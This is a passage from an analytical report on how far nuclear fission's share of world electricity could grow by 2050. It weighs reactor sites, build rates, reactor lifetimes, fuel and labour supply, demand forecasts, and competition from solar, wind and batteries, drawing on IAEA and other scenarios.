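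Sites become a serious constraint at 1,450 GW. The American goal of 400 GW requires about 300 GW of new reactors, but the 2024 study's highest estimates for nuclear and coal sites add up to 265 GW. The goal is physically possible because the country has other suitable land, but developers would need nearly every listed site and some new ones. If only half of the 265 GW proved usable and developers opened no new sites, the shortfall would lower fission's share of world electricity by about 1.9 percentage points.

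In the 1970s, planners hoped to avoid this problem by putting many reactors in one place. Congress ordered a survey of possible "nuclear energy centers", and the NRC's 1976 report considered clusters of 10 to 40 reactors. With 20 reactors of 1.2 GW at each site, 1,450 GW would need about 60 sites, compared with about 800 at the present American average of 1.8 GW per plant.

Nobody has built a centre that large. The biggest operating plant, Hanul in South Korea, has eight reactors and about 8.7 GW of capacity. Building reactors in large clusters means persuading fewer communities, but the clusters need high-capacity power lines and a great deal of water, and one event can shut down every reactor at a site. An earthquake in 2007 shut down the whole Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant. None of its seven reactors restarted for almost two years, and some stayed idle longer.

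## How fast reactors can be built, and how long they run

Even with enough sites, builders have to add reactors faster than old ones close. World capacity in any future year follows from a simple sum:

future capacity = today's capacity − retirements + restarts and uprates + new plants

An uprate is a change to an existing reactor, such as a more efficient turbine, that lets it deliver more power. The same forecast total for 2050 can come from very different combinations of new reactors, uprates and life extensions, because keeping an old reactor open adds as much to the total as building a new one of the same size.

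### The IAEA's two cases as a sum

The IAEA's 2025 edition gives most of the terms, in net gigawatts.

| | High case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| Operating at the end of 2024 | 377 | 377 |
| Retired by 2050 | −81 | −156 |
| New plants by 2050 | +676 | +320 |
| Sum | 972 | 541 |
| Published total for 2050 | 992 | 561 |
| Unexplained | 20 | 20 |

In Northern America and Southern Asia, new plants minus retirements account for the whole change in capacity. In Central and Eastern Asia, they fall about 20 GW short of it in both cases. The difference is probably idle Japanese reactors restarting, since the IAEA listed 19.7 GW of reactors worldwide as suspended, nearly all of it in Japan. Uprates must be small or counted with the new plants, because the North American figures add up without them.

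If this reading is right, even the supposedly conservative low case has every idle Japanese reactor running in 2050. That is generous, because Japan's regulator has already rejected one of them, Tsuruga 2, and several others have waited more than a decade for permission.

The new plants average 26 GW a year over 26 years in the high case and 12 GW a year in the low case. The rates are slightly higher in the 2026 edition. According to Hunt, its additions by 2060 total 1,017 GW in the high case, or 29 GW a year, and 521 GW in the low case, or 15 GW a year.

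The high case also relies on very old reactors. About two-thirds of the capacity operating at the end of 2024 had been running for more than 30 years, so it would be over 65 years old in 2060. The high case keeps 70% of today's capacity open until then. Even if every younger reactor survived, about 140 GW would have to run past 65 years. In the low case, almost two-thirds of today's reactors close by 2060. The published total adds up only if about 40% of today's capacity is still running then, so the reactors that close must be mostly the smaller ones.

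### Required rates and past rates

| Period | New capacity, GW a year |
|---|---|
| World, average of the past 20 years | 5 |
| World, 2024 | 7 |
| World, mid-1980s peak | about 30 |
| IAEA 2025 low case, to 2050 | 12 |
| IAEA 2025 high case, to 2050 | 26 |
| All national targets, 2026–2030 | 14 |
| All national targets, 2031–2035 | 22 |
| All national targets, 2036–2040 | 49 |
| All national targets, 2041–2045 | 52 |
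| All national targets, 2046–2050 | 65 |

The rates for national targets come from the January edition of the World Nuclear Association's outlook. The low case requires building reactors at more than twice the recent pace. The high case requires building them at close to the historical peak rate for a quarter of a century, though the industry held that peak for only about three years.

However, the world now has much more industry and generates about three times as much electricity as in 1985, so 26 GW a year would be a smaller effort relative to the size of the power system. In March 1974 the French government decided to meet most new electricity demand with reactors, and France's nuclear capacity grew from about 14 GW in 1980 to 56 GW in 1990. That was over 4 GW a year in a country using roughly 300 TWh of electricity annually. Relative to electricity use, the high case's rate is less than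 a tenth of France's.

France had advantages that the world as a whole lacks, including a single state utility whose debt the government backed. Inflated forecasts of electricity demand also kept up the pace of construction, and reactor orders stopped once the country had more capacity than it could use.

China is the only country now building on that scale. IntelliNews' *Nuclear generation hits fresh record as Asia drives expansion* reports that China has 64 GW of operable capacity and about 42 GW under construction. China connected about 8 GW in 2018, its best year by capacity, but far less in most years since, because it started building hardly any reactors between 2016 and 2018. The reactors it has started building since 2022 should raise new connections to around 10 GW a year by the early 2030s.

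The World Nuclear Association counts eleven construction starts in 2025, nine in China and two in Russia, the same total as in 2024. In the past 40 years, only 2009 and 2010 had more. The Status Report counts twelve for 2025 because it includes one in South Korea. According to Green, 234 reactors were under construction at the end of the 1970s, more than three times as many as now.

The high case is most demanding in Northern America, where it adds 132 GW, nearly all of it after 2030, or more than 6 GW a year. American capacity grew by about 5 GW a year in the 1980s, when the industry was finishing plants ordered over the previous 15 years. The industry would now have to exceed that rate starting from almost no construction. The high case adds more in Central and Eastern Asia, 195 GW between 2030 and 2050, or about 10 GW a year, but China could supply that by continuing at its present rate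 of starts.

The 2025 low case seems conservative for Asia. It projects that the region will add about 160 GW by 2050, some 70% of it by 2040, so construction slows to around 5 GW a year in the 2040s. China alone now starts building twice that much each year. If China kept up that pace, world capacity could exceed the low case even if the West built very little.

### How long construction takes

Construction time normally means the time from the first concrete for the reactor building to the first electricity sent to the grid. These examples show how much it varies.

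| Reactor | Country | First concrete | First power | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 | Japan | 1992 | 1996 | 3.2 |
| Zhangzhou 2 | China | 2020 | 2025 | 5.2 |
| Karachi 2 | Pakistan (Chinese builder) | 2015 | 2021 | 5.6 |
| Belarusian 1 | Belarus (Russian builder) | 2013 | 2020 | 7.0 |
| Barakah 1 | Emirates (Korean builder) | 2012 | 2020 | 8.1 |
| Vogtle 3 | United States | 2013 | 2023 | 10.1 |
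| Shin Hanul 2 | South Korea | 2013 | 2023 | 10.5 |
| Leningrad II-2 | Russia | 2010 | 2020 | 10.5 |
| Rajasthan 7 | India | 2011 | 2025 | 13.6 |
| Olkiluoto 3 | Finland | 2005 | 2022 | 16.6 |
| Flamanville 3 | France | 2007 | 2024 | 17.0 |

Experienced countries usually build reactors faster, but not always. South Korea never stopped building them, yet its Shin Hanul 2 took twice as long as China's Zhangzhou 2, partly because political support weakened.

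The 16 reactors connected to the grid between 2023 and 2025 took an average of 10.9 years to build. The average falls to 9.1 years without one outlier, almost certainly Mochovce 3 in Slovakia, which was begun in 1987. Long averages often reflect suspended projects. Among reactors now under construction, the World Nuclear Association finds only one, an Indian breeder prototype, on which work has continued for more than ten years without a break.

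Construction times affect a forecast in two ways. When starts are steady, the amount under construction is:

capacity under construction = capacity started each year × average construction time

World Nuclear News reports that nearly 90 GW of reactor capacity was under construction in mid-2026. If reactors took seven years to build, this would add about 13 GW a year, close to the low case. If they took 10.9 years, it would add only 8 GW a year. Even with seven-year builds, the high case would need about 180 GW under construction at any time.

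Slower construction also means that work must start earlier to finish by 2050. Of the high case's 676 GW, 64 GW was already under construction at the end of 2024. If reactors take five years to build, the other 612 GW must be started by 2045, or about 31 GW a year. If they take ten years, it must be started by 2040, or about 41 GW a year. The low case requires 13 GW of starts a year with five-year construction and 17 GW with ten-year construction. Builders started 10 GW in 2024 and about 12 GW in 2025, so the low case is achievable if most projects are built as quickly as China's.

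Builders have abandoned roughly one in nine of the power reactors they have started since the 1950s. Allowing for that rate of failure would raise the number of construction starts required by an eighth. Developers cancel many more projects before pouring any concrete.

### What ends a reactor's life

Owners can replace most of a nuclear plant, including its turbines, pumps, control systems and steam generators, but it isn't practical to replace the reactor vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel.

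Neutrons from the fuel knock atoms in the vessel's steel out of place, which gradually makes the steel brittle. This steel is tough when hot and brittle when cold, and radiation raises the transition temperature between the two. If cold water floods a hot, pressurized vessel in an emergency and the steel has become brittle enough, a small existing flaw could grow into a crack through the wall. American rules require further analysis or other action before the transition temperature passes 132°C for plates and 149°C for welds that run around the vessel.

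Operators track the damage by testing steel samples that sit closer to the fuel than the vessel wall does and so age faster. They can slow the damage by putting nearly spent fuel at the edge of the core. Russian engineers have reversed much of it by heating vessels to about 450°C for several days. Embrittlement was one reason that one American plant, Yankee Rowe, closed in 1992, but vessels made since the 1970s generally contain less copper, the impurity that speeds up the damage most.

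Concrete is the other part that is hard to replace. Chemical reactions or rusting steel reinforcement can crack it, and decades of radiation weaken the concrete nearest the reactor. At Crystal River in Florida, workers cut into the containment building in 2009 to replace the steam generators, and the wall split into layers. The owner closed the plant for good in 2013 because repairs would have cost too much.

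More often the owner or the government decides that a working reactor isn't worth keeping. Kewaunee in Wisconsin closed in 2013 and Vermont Yankee in 2014 because cheap gas had pushed down the price of electricity, although both plants' licences ran into the 2030s. The World Nuclear Association attributes four of the seven reactor closures in 2025 to political decisions.

Thirteen American reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, about one in eight of the country's fleet. If today's world fleet closed at the same rate until 2050, it would lose about 105 GW, which is between the retirements in the IAEA's high and low cases. Owners are now trying to restart three of the thirteen, which suggests that higher electricity prices can reverse some closures made for economic reasons.

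### What a licence to 80 years means

American reactor licences originally lasted 40 years, which Congress chose mainly for economic reasons. The regulator can renew them for 20 years at a time if the owner shows how it will manage ageing in the vessel, concrete and cables. Nearly all the reactors now running have permission to operate for 60 years, and more than a dozen for 80. Even with a renewed licence, the owner can decide not to pay for repairs.

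France sets no fixed end date and reviews each reactor every ten years. Japan limits reactors to 60 years, but since 2025 it has let owners exclude time that reactors spent shut down for regulatory or legal reasons. Some of the idle reactors in the IAEA's sum could be well over 60 years old by 2050, and would need this exclusion to run then.

No power reactor has yet run for 60 years. The oldest still running, including Beznau 1 in Switzerland and Nine Mile Point 1 in New York State, started in 1969. The World Nuclear Association counts 46 reactors more than 50 years old, about a tenth of the world's total. The average age at closure rose from 47.3 years in 2024 to 48.7 in 2025. In January, the association said it saw "no indication of an upper limit" on operating life.

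The association's evidence is that old reactors perform about as well as young ones. But owners tend to close the reactors that perform badly, so those still running at 50 tend to be the better ones. The data therefore support running good reactors past 50, but provide little evidence about how many will reach 80.

### How much lifetimes change the total

The association's total of 1,457 GW for 2050 includes 401 GW (gross) of existing reactors, of which 230 GW would be more than 60 years old. If every reactor closed at 60, the total would fall to 1,227 GW, barely enough to meet the tripling pledge even if every country met its national targets. Replacing the lost capacity would require builders to complete another 9 GW a year for 25 years, nearly double their recent average.

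This loss would barely change the association's published total, because early closures, like cancelled projects, would mostly move capacity into the category of targets without projects.

Applying its age figures to the IAEA's 2025 cases, without changing their new plants or operating rates, gives these approximate results in net gigawatts.

| | As published | Every reactor closes at 60 | Nearly all run up to 80 |
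|---|---|---|---|
| High case, capacity in 2050 | 992 | 830 | 1,050 |
| High case, share of electricity | 12.5% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Low case, capacity in 2050 | 561 | 480 | 700 |
| Low case, share of electricity | 7.2% | 6.2% | 9.0% |

Running reactors for 80 years instead of 60 would keep about 220 GW more capacity in operation, enough to add nearly three percentage points to fission's share of the world's electricity. With 80-year lives, fission would slightly raise its share even at the low case's rate of construction. Extending reactor lives is the cheapest way to support that share, and it requires no new industry.

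The published low case falls between the two. It includes 156 GW of retirements, or 41% of the 2024 fleet. About 40% of that fleet will be over 65 in 2050, so closing every reactor at 65 would retire about the same capacity. No reactor has run that long yet, but 65 years seems a reasonable central assumption given the licences already granted.

Longer reactor lives also postpone the need for replacements. World capacity grew by more than 180 GW in the 1980s, and the reactors built then will turn 80 in the 2060s. A forecast that relies on them in 2060 therefore implies a great deal of replacement building within the following decade.

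### Forgings, fuel and workers

A large reactor vessel starts as steel ingots weighing up to several hundred tonnes, which a press forges into rings. Only a few companies can make the largest pieces, mainly in Japan, China, South Korea and Russia. The IAEA's high case would need about 16 vessels a year for 1.2 GW reactors, and about 20 smaller ones for 300 MW modular reactors. Manufacturers supplied more than 30 vessels a year for the plants that started up in the mid-1980s, and a new press takes about five years to install. A shortage of forgings could therefore delay projects in the early 2030s, but manufacturers have plenty of time to expand before 2050 if they expect the orders.

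Most reactors also need enriched uranium, in which the fissile form, uranium-235, makes up 3% to 5% of the metal instead of the natural 0.7%. The industry measures enrichment in separative work units (SWU), and a 1 GW reactor uses roughly 130,000 a year. World capacity is about 60 million SWU a year and would have to double to supply the high case's 992 GW. Companies can add centrifuges in stages over a few years, so capacity could easily double by 2050.

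Russia's share of enrichment capacity, over 40%, is the more pressing difficulty. The United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium in 2024, with waivers until the end of 2027, and Western suppliers are only partway through replacing those imports. Some new designs need uranium enriched to between 5% and 20%, which for years only Russia sold commercially. TerraPower delayed its first reactor by at least two years because it could not get this fuel.

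The 2024 edition of the "Red Book", a uranium survey by the Nuclear Energy Agency and the IAEA, lists about 7.9 million tonnes of identified resources at costs of up to $260 per kilogram. Reactors need about 59,000 tonnes a year, so these resources would last more than 130 years at today's rate. At the same use per gigawatt, the high case would consume about 2.5 million tonnes by 2050. Running 992 GW of reactors for another 60 years would take a further 8.9 million tonnes, which is more than all the identified resources.

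Better enrichment can stretch the supply. The natural uranium needed for each kilogram of fuel is:

natural uranium = (fuel enrichment − tails) ÷ (0.711% − tails)

Here "tails" is the percentage of uranium-235 left in the enrichment waste. For each kilogram of fuel enriched to 4.5%, lowering the tails from 0.25% to 0.15% cuts the uranium needed from 9.2 to 7.8 kilograms, a saving of 16%, but takes about 28% more enrichment work. Higher uranium prices would also encourage exploration without making reactors' electricity much more expensive, since an extra $200 per kilogram adds only about $4 to the cost of a megawatt-hour.

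Uranium supply is limited more by how fast it can be mined than by how much is in the ground. The high case would need about 150,000 tonnes a year by 2050, and mines now produce around 60,000. New mines often take 10 to 15 years to open, so shortages are possible in the 2030s if reactor capacity grows faster than miners expect. But output can rise quickly in some places. Kazakhstan's grew from about 2,000 tonnes a year in 2000 to over 23,000 in 2015.

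The supply of skilled workers will probably be the hardest of these limits to relieve. Vogtle employed about 9,000 people at its peak, or 4,500 per reactor. If each large reactor averaged 3,000 workers over seven years of construction, the high case would need about 350,000 on site at once, not counting those building small reactors. That is a modest number worldwide, but the workers have to be in the right countries and have worked on a reactor before.

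The World Nuclear Association puts just over 300 GW of future capacity in China, Russia and South Korea, the three countries that build continuously, and about 530 GW in countries such as the United States, India, France and Britain, which have built recently but not steadily, or not on the scale they now want. Foreign builders can supply only part of the construction capacity these countries lack. Green reports that Russian companies are building 22 reactors abroad and all other exporters together only four, and many Western governments would refuse a Russian builder.

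Welders and engineers can train in a few years, but managers learn to run a reactor project mostly by finishing one. A country that starts building its first reactors in 2028 and takes eight to ten years to finish them won't have an experienced workforce until the late 2030s. It could build much faster in the 2040s if it had ordered enough reactors in the meantime to keep those people employed.

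## Electricity demand and competition from other sources

Build rates and reactor lifetimes determine how much electricity fission can produce. Fission's share also depends on how much electricity people use and how cheaply other sources can supply it.

The IAEA's 2025 edition uses the same projection of total electricity generation in both its cases, reaching 62,944 TWh in 2050. The next table keeps the agency's projections of nuclear output and changes only total generation.

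| Total generation in 2050 | Share, low case | Share, high case |
|---|---|---|
| 20% lower (50,400 TWh) | 9.0% | 15.6% |
| As projected (62,944 TWh) | 7.2% | 12.5% |
| 20% higher (75,500 TWh) | 6.0% | 10.4% |

If electricity demand were 20% lower than projected, fission's share would rise slightly even in the low case. Errors of this size are quite possible, since the agency cut its projection of 2050 demand by nearly a third between its 2016 and 2021 editions. Electricity use grows by 2.8% a year in the projection, and growth half a percentage point faster would raise the 2050 total by 13%.

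The table probably exaggerates the effect, because utilities order fewer reactors when demand is weak. If demand were 20% lower and nuclear output 10% lower, the high-case share would be 14.1% instead of 15.6%.

The IAEA's total grows by about 3.1% a year until 2030, 2.4% in the 2030s and 3.1% in the 2040s. The faster growth in the 2040s accounts for about a third of the fall in the low-case share after 2040. If growth stayed at 2.4%, the share in 2050 would be 7.7% in the low case and 13.4% in the high case.

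### How fast demand is growing

IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate* (2026) forecasts that demand will grow 3.6% this year, driven by industry, appliances, cooling, electric vehicles and data centres. IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) puts growth at 5.5% in China, 7% in India and close to 2% in the United States. In the European Union, demand should grow by around 2% a year to 2030 but won't regain its 2021 level before 2028, according to IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*.

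Advanced economies produce about two-thirds of the world's nuclear electricity, but the IEA expects them to contribute only a fifth of the growth in electricity demand to 2030. Even if each of these countries kept its own nuclear share constant, fission's share of world electricity would fall unless reactors also supplied a good part of the growth in Asia and Africa.

The IEA forecasts that electricity demand will grow by just over 3.5% a year for five years, which implies a world total in 2030 about 2% above the IAEA's. If demand kept growing at 3.5% a year until 2050, it would reach about 74,000 TWh, and fission would supply 10.6% of it in the IAEA's high case.

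Longer outlooks also project strong growth. Argus Media's *Age of electricity has arrived* (2025) reports that electricity demand rises by around 40% by 2035 in two scenarios in the IEA's 2025 outlook and by more than 50% in its Net Zero scenario. The IEA's 2026 outlook attributes much of the growth in energy use to a hotter and richer world. Evans's *IEA* (2026), an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, reports that cooling overtakes heating in 2026 and accounts for 40% of the rise in useful energy over the next decade.

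Projections of total electricity in 2050 vary widely. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear capacity or generation in energy scenarios* collects scenarios from the oil companies Shell, BP and Equinor and the research firm BloombergNEF. Some of the totals below come from dividing nuclear output by nuclear's share of electricity. Shell's figures are for electricity consumed, which is slightly less than electricity generated.

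| Scenario for 2050 | All electricity, TWh | Nuclear, TWh | Fission's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equinor Bridges | 49,900 | 3,655 | 7.3% |
| BloombergNEF, current economics | 53,200 | 3,780 | 7.1% |
| Shell Archipelagos (national security first) | 54,200 | 1,897 | 3.5% |
| Shell Horizon (net zero) | 59,300 | 2,669 | 4.5% |
| BP Net Zero | 69,000 | 5,820 | 8.4% |
| Shell Surge (growth led by AI) | 69,500 | 2,292 | 3.3% |
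| BloombergNEF Net Zero | 86,700 | 8,146 | 9.4% |

Forecasters disagree much more about nuclear output than about electricity demand. The highest forecast of total electricity is 1.7 times the lowest, but the highest forecast of nuclear output is 4.3 times the lowest. In the table, only BloombergNEF's net-zero scenario gives fission a larger share than it has today, and that share is still well below the 12.5% in the IAEA's high case.

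### Data centres

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024, or around 1.5% of the world's electricity consumption, according to the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. The agency expected their use to reach about 945 TWh in 2030. That increase of 530 TWh is less than a tenth of the growth in the IAEA's total over the same period, which is about 6,100 TWh. Estimates made in 2025 may already be too low, but even if data centres used twice as much as the IEA expected in 2030, total world demand would be 2.6% higher.

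The effect of data centres on particular countries can be much larger. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, a summary of that year's IEA outlook, places their expected growth in the United States, China and the European Union. Those regions also have most of the world's reactors, and data centre owners can afford to pay more than most customers for round-the-clock power.

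New electricity demand raises fission's share only if reactors supply a larger share of it than they do of other demand. Suppose data centres add 3,000 TWh to the total electricity in the IAEA's high case for 2050. If reactors supplied a quarter of the addition, fission's share would rise from 12.5% to 13.1%. If other sources supplied all of it, fission's share would fall to 11.9%.

Shell's Surge scenario is an example of the second outcome. AI and strong economic growth raise its electricity demand above that of Shell's other two scenarios. But its nuclear capacity in 2050 is 429 GW, less than in 2025, and fission's share is the lowest in the table. Small reactors start to spread in the 2040s, and nuclear capacity reaches 1,157 GW by 2100.

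### How a model arrives at a share

Most long-range scenarios come from least-cost models, which calculate the cheapest mix of plants that meets demand within set limits. Four kinds of assumption largely determine how much fission that mix includes.

The cost of each source matters most. The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, whose members span Europe, North America and Central Asia, ran two scenarios that both aimed for carbon neutrality by 2050. According to the World Nuclear Association, the second assumed that small reactors cost no more to build than large ones, take much less time to build and run more flexibly. It also made carbon capture and hydrogen more attractive. Nuclear output in 2050 was 6,235 TWh in the second scenario, compared with 4,400 TWh in the first, and fission's share of the region's electricity was 28% instead of 20%.

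Modellers then add a carbon price or an emissions limit. A gas plant emits roughly 0.37 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a price of $100 a tonne adds about $37 to the cost of each megawatt-hour. That can make nuclear power cheaper than gas, but it doesn't make it more competitive with solar and wind.

Many models also cap how fast an industry can grow. If builders complete 5 GW of reactors in the first year and can raise that figure by at most 5% a year, they can build about 240 GW in 25 years. A 10% cap allows about 490 GW, and a 15% cap allows about 1,060 GW. Shell limits the yearly growth of both nuclear and renewables in each country, and bases the nuclear limits mainly on public acceptance, energy security and safety.

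The remaining assumption is a rule for dividing the market between sources with similar costs. A strict least-cost model gives everything to the cheapest source up to its limit, as IIASA's did in 1981. The logit rule, which the IEA uses in parts of its model, leaves something for costlier sources, because real buyers face different local prices. For fission and one competitor:

fission's share of new supply = F^(−γ) ÷ (F^(−γ) + C^(−γ))

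Here F is the cost of fission, C is the cost of the competitor, and γ measures how strongly buyers respond to price. The table assumes that C is $80 per MWh.

| Cost of fission per MWh | γ = 3 | γ = 10 | Strict least cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 34% | 10% | 0% |
| $90 | 41% | 24% | 0% |
| $80 | 50% | 50% | either |
| $70 | 60% | 79% | 100% |

At $100, fission's share of new supply can be a third, a tenth or nothing, depending on γ, which readers of a scenario rarely see. A high γ also makes the share very sensitive to cost, so a 10% fall in the price of nuclear electricity more than doubles it in the middle column.

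### The scenarios of the IPCC's Sixth Assessment

The IPCC's 2022 assessment drew on many such models. Its 1.5°C scenarios have between 121 GW and over 2,000 GW of nuclear capacity in 2050. If reactors ran as much as today's, they would generate between 900 and more than 14,600 TWh a year.

The middle half of the scenarios spans a narrower range, from 495 to 1,254 GW, or about 3,600 to 9,200 TWh. If the world used 80,000 TWh of electricity, that would be 4.5% to 11.5% of the total, and the median of 832 GW would be 7.6%. Nuclear capacity grows in around 80% of the scenarios, so most of them combine more capacity with a share near or below today's.

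Forecasts of fission's share differ partly because of assumed costs and growth caps, and partly because of which alternatives the modellers allow. A scenario with plenty of cheap carbon capture or biomass needs less fission, and some teams deliberately restrict reactors to see what happens without them. Global models divide the year into only a few periods or use rules of thumb for cloudy and windless weather, so they can misjudge how much backup a grid needs. Many models used solar and battery costs that soon proved too high, which would have favoured fission.

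The IPCC collected scenarios that researchers had already produced, and a few modelling teams supplied many of them. The range is therefore not a probability distribution, and the median of 832 GW is the middle value among the scenarios modellers tried, not an estimate of the most likely capacity.

The industry's objections to these models are partly persuasive. The World Nuclear Association notes that the IEA's model assumes reactors last 45 to 60 years unless otherwise specified, while many American reactors already have permission to run longer. It also considers the efficiency savings in the IEA's 2024 Net Zero scenario implausible, because energy supply per person falls by 28% by 2050. But if people used more energy than the scenario assumes, total electricity generation would probably be higher too, so fission would need more reactors to keep the same share.

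### What firm power is worth

The best argument for a larger nuclear share is that a grid with almost no emissions needs some firm power. Sepulveda, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) tested this in *The Role of Firm Low-Carbon Electricity Resources in Deep Decarbonization of Power Generation*. They modelled two American-style power systems, one with a northern climate and one with a southern, and balanced supply and demand hour by hour. They ran nearly 1,000 cases, with and without firm low-carbon plants, under different technology costs and increasingly tight emissions limits.

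In the cases with no emissions, firm plants lowered the cost of electricity by 10% to 62%. Batteries and flexible demand helped, but could not replace firm plants through long spells of poor weather.

The firm plants in the study included gas with carbon capture and bioenergy as well as fission, so these savings aren't due to fission alone. The savings also appeared most consistently when emissions were below about 50 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, and the world average is still above 400. Until a country gets close to zero emissions, it can cover dark, windless weeks with ordinary gas plants that run for a few hundred hours a year.

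That weakens the argument as a basis for forecasts. Evans reports that, according to the IEA, the world is still on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century. If governments allow that much warming, most grids will keep fossil backup well past 2050, and few buyers will have to pay extra for firm power without emissions.

In *Stylized least-cost analysis of flexible nuclear power in deeply decarbonized electricity systems considering wind and solar resources worldwide*, Duan, Petroski and colleagues (2022) modelled when fission would become part of the cheapest grid in 42 countries and regions, using hourly weather and demand. They ran the model with reactors at about $6,300 per kW, an official US estimate at the time, and at $4,000. Differences between countries came mostly from wind. At the higher cost, fission entered only in the last stages of cutting emissions in windy countries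 such as the United States, but earlier in countries with poor wind, such as Brazil. At $4,000, it was competitive in many more places.

China builds reactors for about $2,500 per kW, well below both figures, while Vogtle cost about $11,000 per kW before interest. On this evidence, reactors at Chinese prices are worth building almost anywhere with strict emissions limits, but reactors at recent Western prices are hard to justify even where the wind is poor. The model is simplified and leaves out most limits on transmission, so its cost thresholds are rough.

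### Grids without fission

Other researchers find that grids can manage without new reactors at an acceptable cost. *Radical transformation pathway towards sustainable electricity via evolutionary steps* (Bogdanov, Farfan and colleagues, 2019) models a path to fully renewable electricity in 2050 across 145 regions covering the world. In this model, solar supplies 69% of electricity in 2050 and wind 18%, and the average cost falls from €70 per MWh in 2015 to €52 in 2050.

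The study shows that such a system could be affordable if solar panels and batteries keep getting cheaper. The researchers ruled out new nuclear projects from the start, so the study doesn't show that reactors would make the system more expensive.

*Cost and system effects of nuclear power in carbon-neutral energy systems* (Thellufsen, Lund and colleagues, 2024) compares a Danish energy system that includes a large amount of nuclear power with one based on renewables alone. The nuclear system cost €1.2 billion a year more. Reactors would have to cost €1,550 per kW to compete, which is less than they cost even in China. Denmark can use surplus wind power to make hydrogen and to store heat in its district heating networks, so steady output earns less of a premium.

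Kan, Hedenus and Reichenberg (2020) modeled Sweden's electricity system with a limit of 10 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour and found little or no saving from replacing the country's old reactors with new ones. Sweden's dams supply much of the on-demand power that firm plants supplied in the American study.

These results conflict less than the dispute between their supporters suggests, because the case for reactors varies by country. Denmark has excellent wind, Sweden has plenty of hydropower, and both can trade electricity with their neighbours. A crowded country with weak wind, few dams and long winters has a much stronger reason to build reactors. South Korea and parts of eastern Europe fit that description better than most of the places where electricity demand is growing fastest, which are sunny all year.

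### Solar, wind and batteries

The International Renewable Energy Agency put the average cost of electricity from plants completed in 2024 at $43 per MWh for solar and $34 for onshore wind. The IEA estimates that electricity from new large reactors would cost $50–70 per MWh in China and $60–110 in the West if builders keep to budget.

Batteries are closing part of the gap between cheap and dependable power. In late 2025 the energy research group Ember estimated that a large battery project outside China and the United States cost about $125 per kilowatt-hour of storage. That adds about $65 to each megawatt-hour that passes through the battery. If half of a solar farm's output goes through the battery for use at night, the average cost is:

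$43 + (0.5 × $65) ≈ $76 per MWh

This is in the lower part of the range for new Western reactors, and developers can finish such a project within a year or two. It particularly suits hot countries, because air conditioning raises demand on sunny days and in the evenings that follow.

The calculation works only for a battery that charges and discharges every day. Nearly all of a battery's cost is the purchase price, so if its owner used it only ten times a year, to get through the worst winter weeks, each megawatt-hour it stored would cost over $2,000. Sepulveda and colleagues estimated in 2021 that storage capacity would need to cost $1 per kilowatt-hour or less to displace firm plants entirely, given present patterns of demand. Underground hydrogen storage might come near that cost, but turning electricity into hydrogen and back loses more than half the energy.

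Renewables are also being deployed much faster than fission. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *IEA 2026 electricity report* forecasts that renewable generation will grow by about 1,000 TWh a year to 2030, with solar providing more than 60% of the increase. One year of solar growth is about equal to what all the reactors now under construction would generate in a year. The IEA expects renewables and nuclear together to rise from 42% of the world's electricity to 50% by 2030, and renewables will supply all of that gain if fission's share holds steady or falls.

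Carbon Brief's *IEA*, which covers the agency's 2025 outlook, gives projected increases by 2035 of 344% for solar, 178% for wind and 39% for nuclear under stated policies. Applied to 2024 output, those percentages add roughly 7,400 TWh of solar, 4,300 TWh of wind and 1,000 TWh of nuclear.

Grids may slow this growth. The IEA counts more than 2,500 GW of projects stuck in connection queues, including renewables, storage and large users such as data centres. It thinks better equipment and more flexible connection rules could let up to 1,600 GW connect fairly soon, but yearly spending on grids also has to rise by 50% by 2030. A reactor on the site of an old coal plant avoids much of this problem. Solar power also loses value as more of it is generated at the same hours, so its growth should slow where there is already a lot of it.

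To keep a share of about 9%, fission needs to be the preferred source for only a small part of demand, so it doesn't have to beat solar overall. Poor wind, scarce land or a desire for long-lasting fuel can each make it the preferred source. To exceed 15%, it would have to compete for ordinary demand in sunny countries, where solar with batteries is already hard to match.

### Heat, hydrogen and ships

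Fission could also supply energy that does not go through the grid. This would leave its share of electricity unchanged but add to its share of final energy. In the IAEA's 2025 cases, fission's share of final energy is 3.1% to 5.4% in 2050.

Reactors already heat some homes, including most of those in the Chinese city of Haiyang, but the heat sold is only about 0.1% of their output. Ordinary reactors produce heat at around 300°C, which suits buildings, paper mills and some chemical plants, but making steel and cement requires much higher temperatures. The heat also has to be used fairly close to the reactor.

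Electric heat pumps compete strongly with piped reactor heat for supplying low-temperature heat. A reactor turns three units of heat into one unit of electricity, which a heat pump can use to deliver about three units of heat to a building hundreds of kilometres away. Piping the reactor's heat directly therefore saves little energy, and it ties the customer to one plant.

Hydrogen is a larger potential market. The world uses about 100 million tonnes a year, nearly all made from fossil fuels. Making a kilogram by splitting water takes about 52 kilowatt-hours, so making all of it this way would take 5,200 TWh a year, the output of about 700 GW of reactors. Reactors would keep the equipment running day and night, but at $80 per MWh the electricity alone costs over $4 per kilogram. Hydrogen from natural gas usually costs $1 to $2 where gas is cheap. Shell's Horizon scenario has 108 GW of nuclear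 capacity making hydrogen in 2050 and 34 GW making liquid fuels, in addition to 479 GW supplying the grid.

About 160 ships run on reactors, nearly all of them naval vessels or Russian icebreakers. A nuclear cargo ship could sail for years without refuelling. But its owner would need permission from every port it visits and an insurer willing to cover an accident there.

The IAEA puts heat sold through networks at 4% of final energy, so supplying a tenth of that heat in 2050 would add 0.4 percentage points to fission's share. Making a tenth of today's hydrogen would add about 0.3 points, although much of that hydrogen goes into fertiliser and other products that energy statistics often count separately. Replacing a tenth of the fuel that ships burn would also add about 0.3 points. By this rough calculation, the three uses together would raise fission's share of final energy by about one percentage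 point, roughly a third of what electricity contributes in the low case. Each would require an industry that barely exists today.

The IEA's 2026 outlook puts new emphasis on useful energy, a measure that counts only the energy that does the job people want, such as moving a car. Petrol engines waste most of their fuel and electric motors waste little, so electricity already has a larger share of useful energy than of final energy. Fission's share is also larger by this measure, with no change in the number of reactors.
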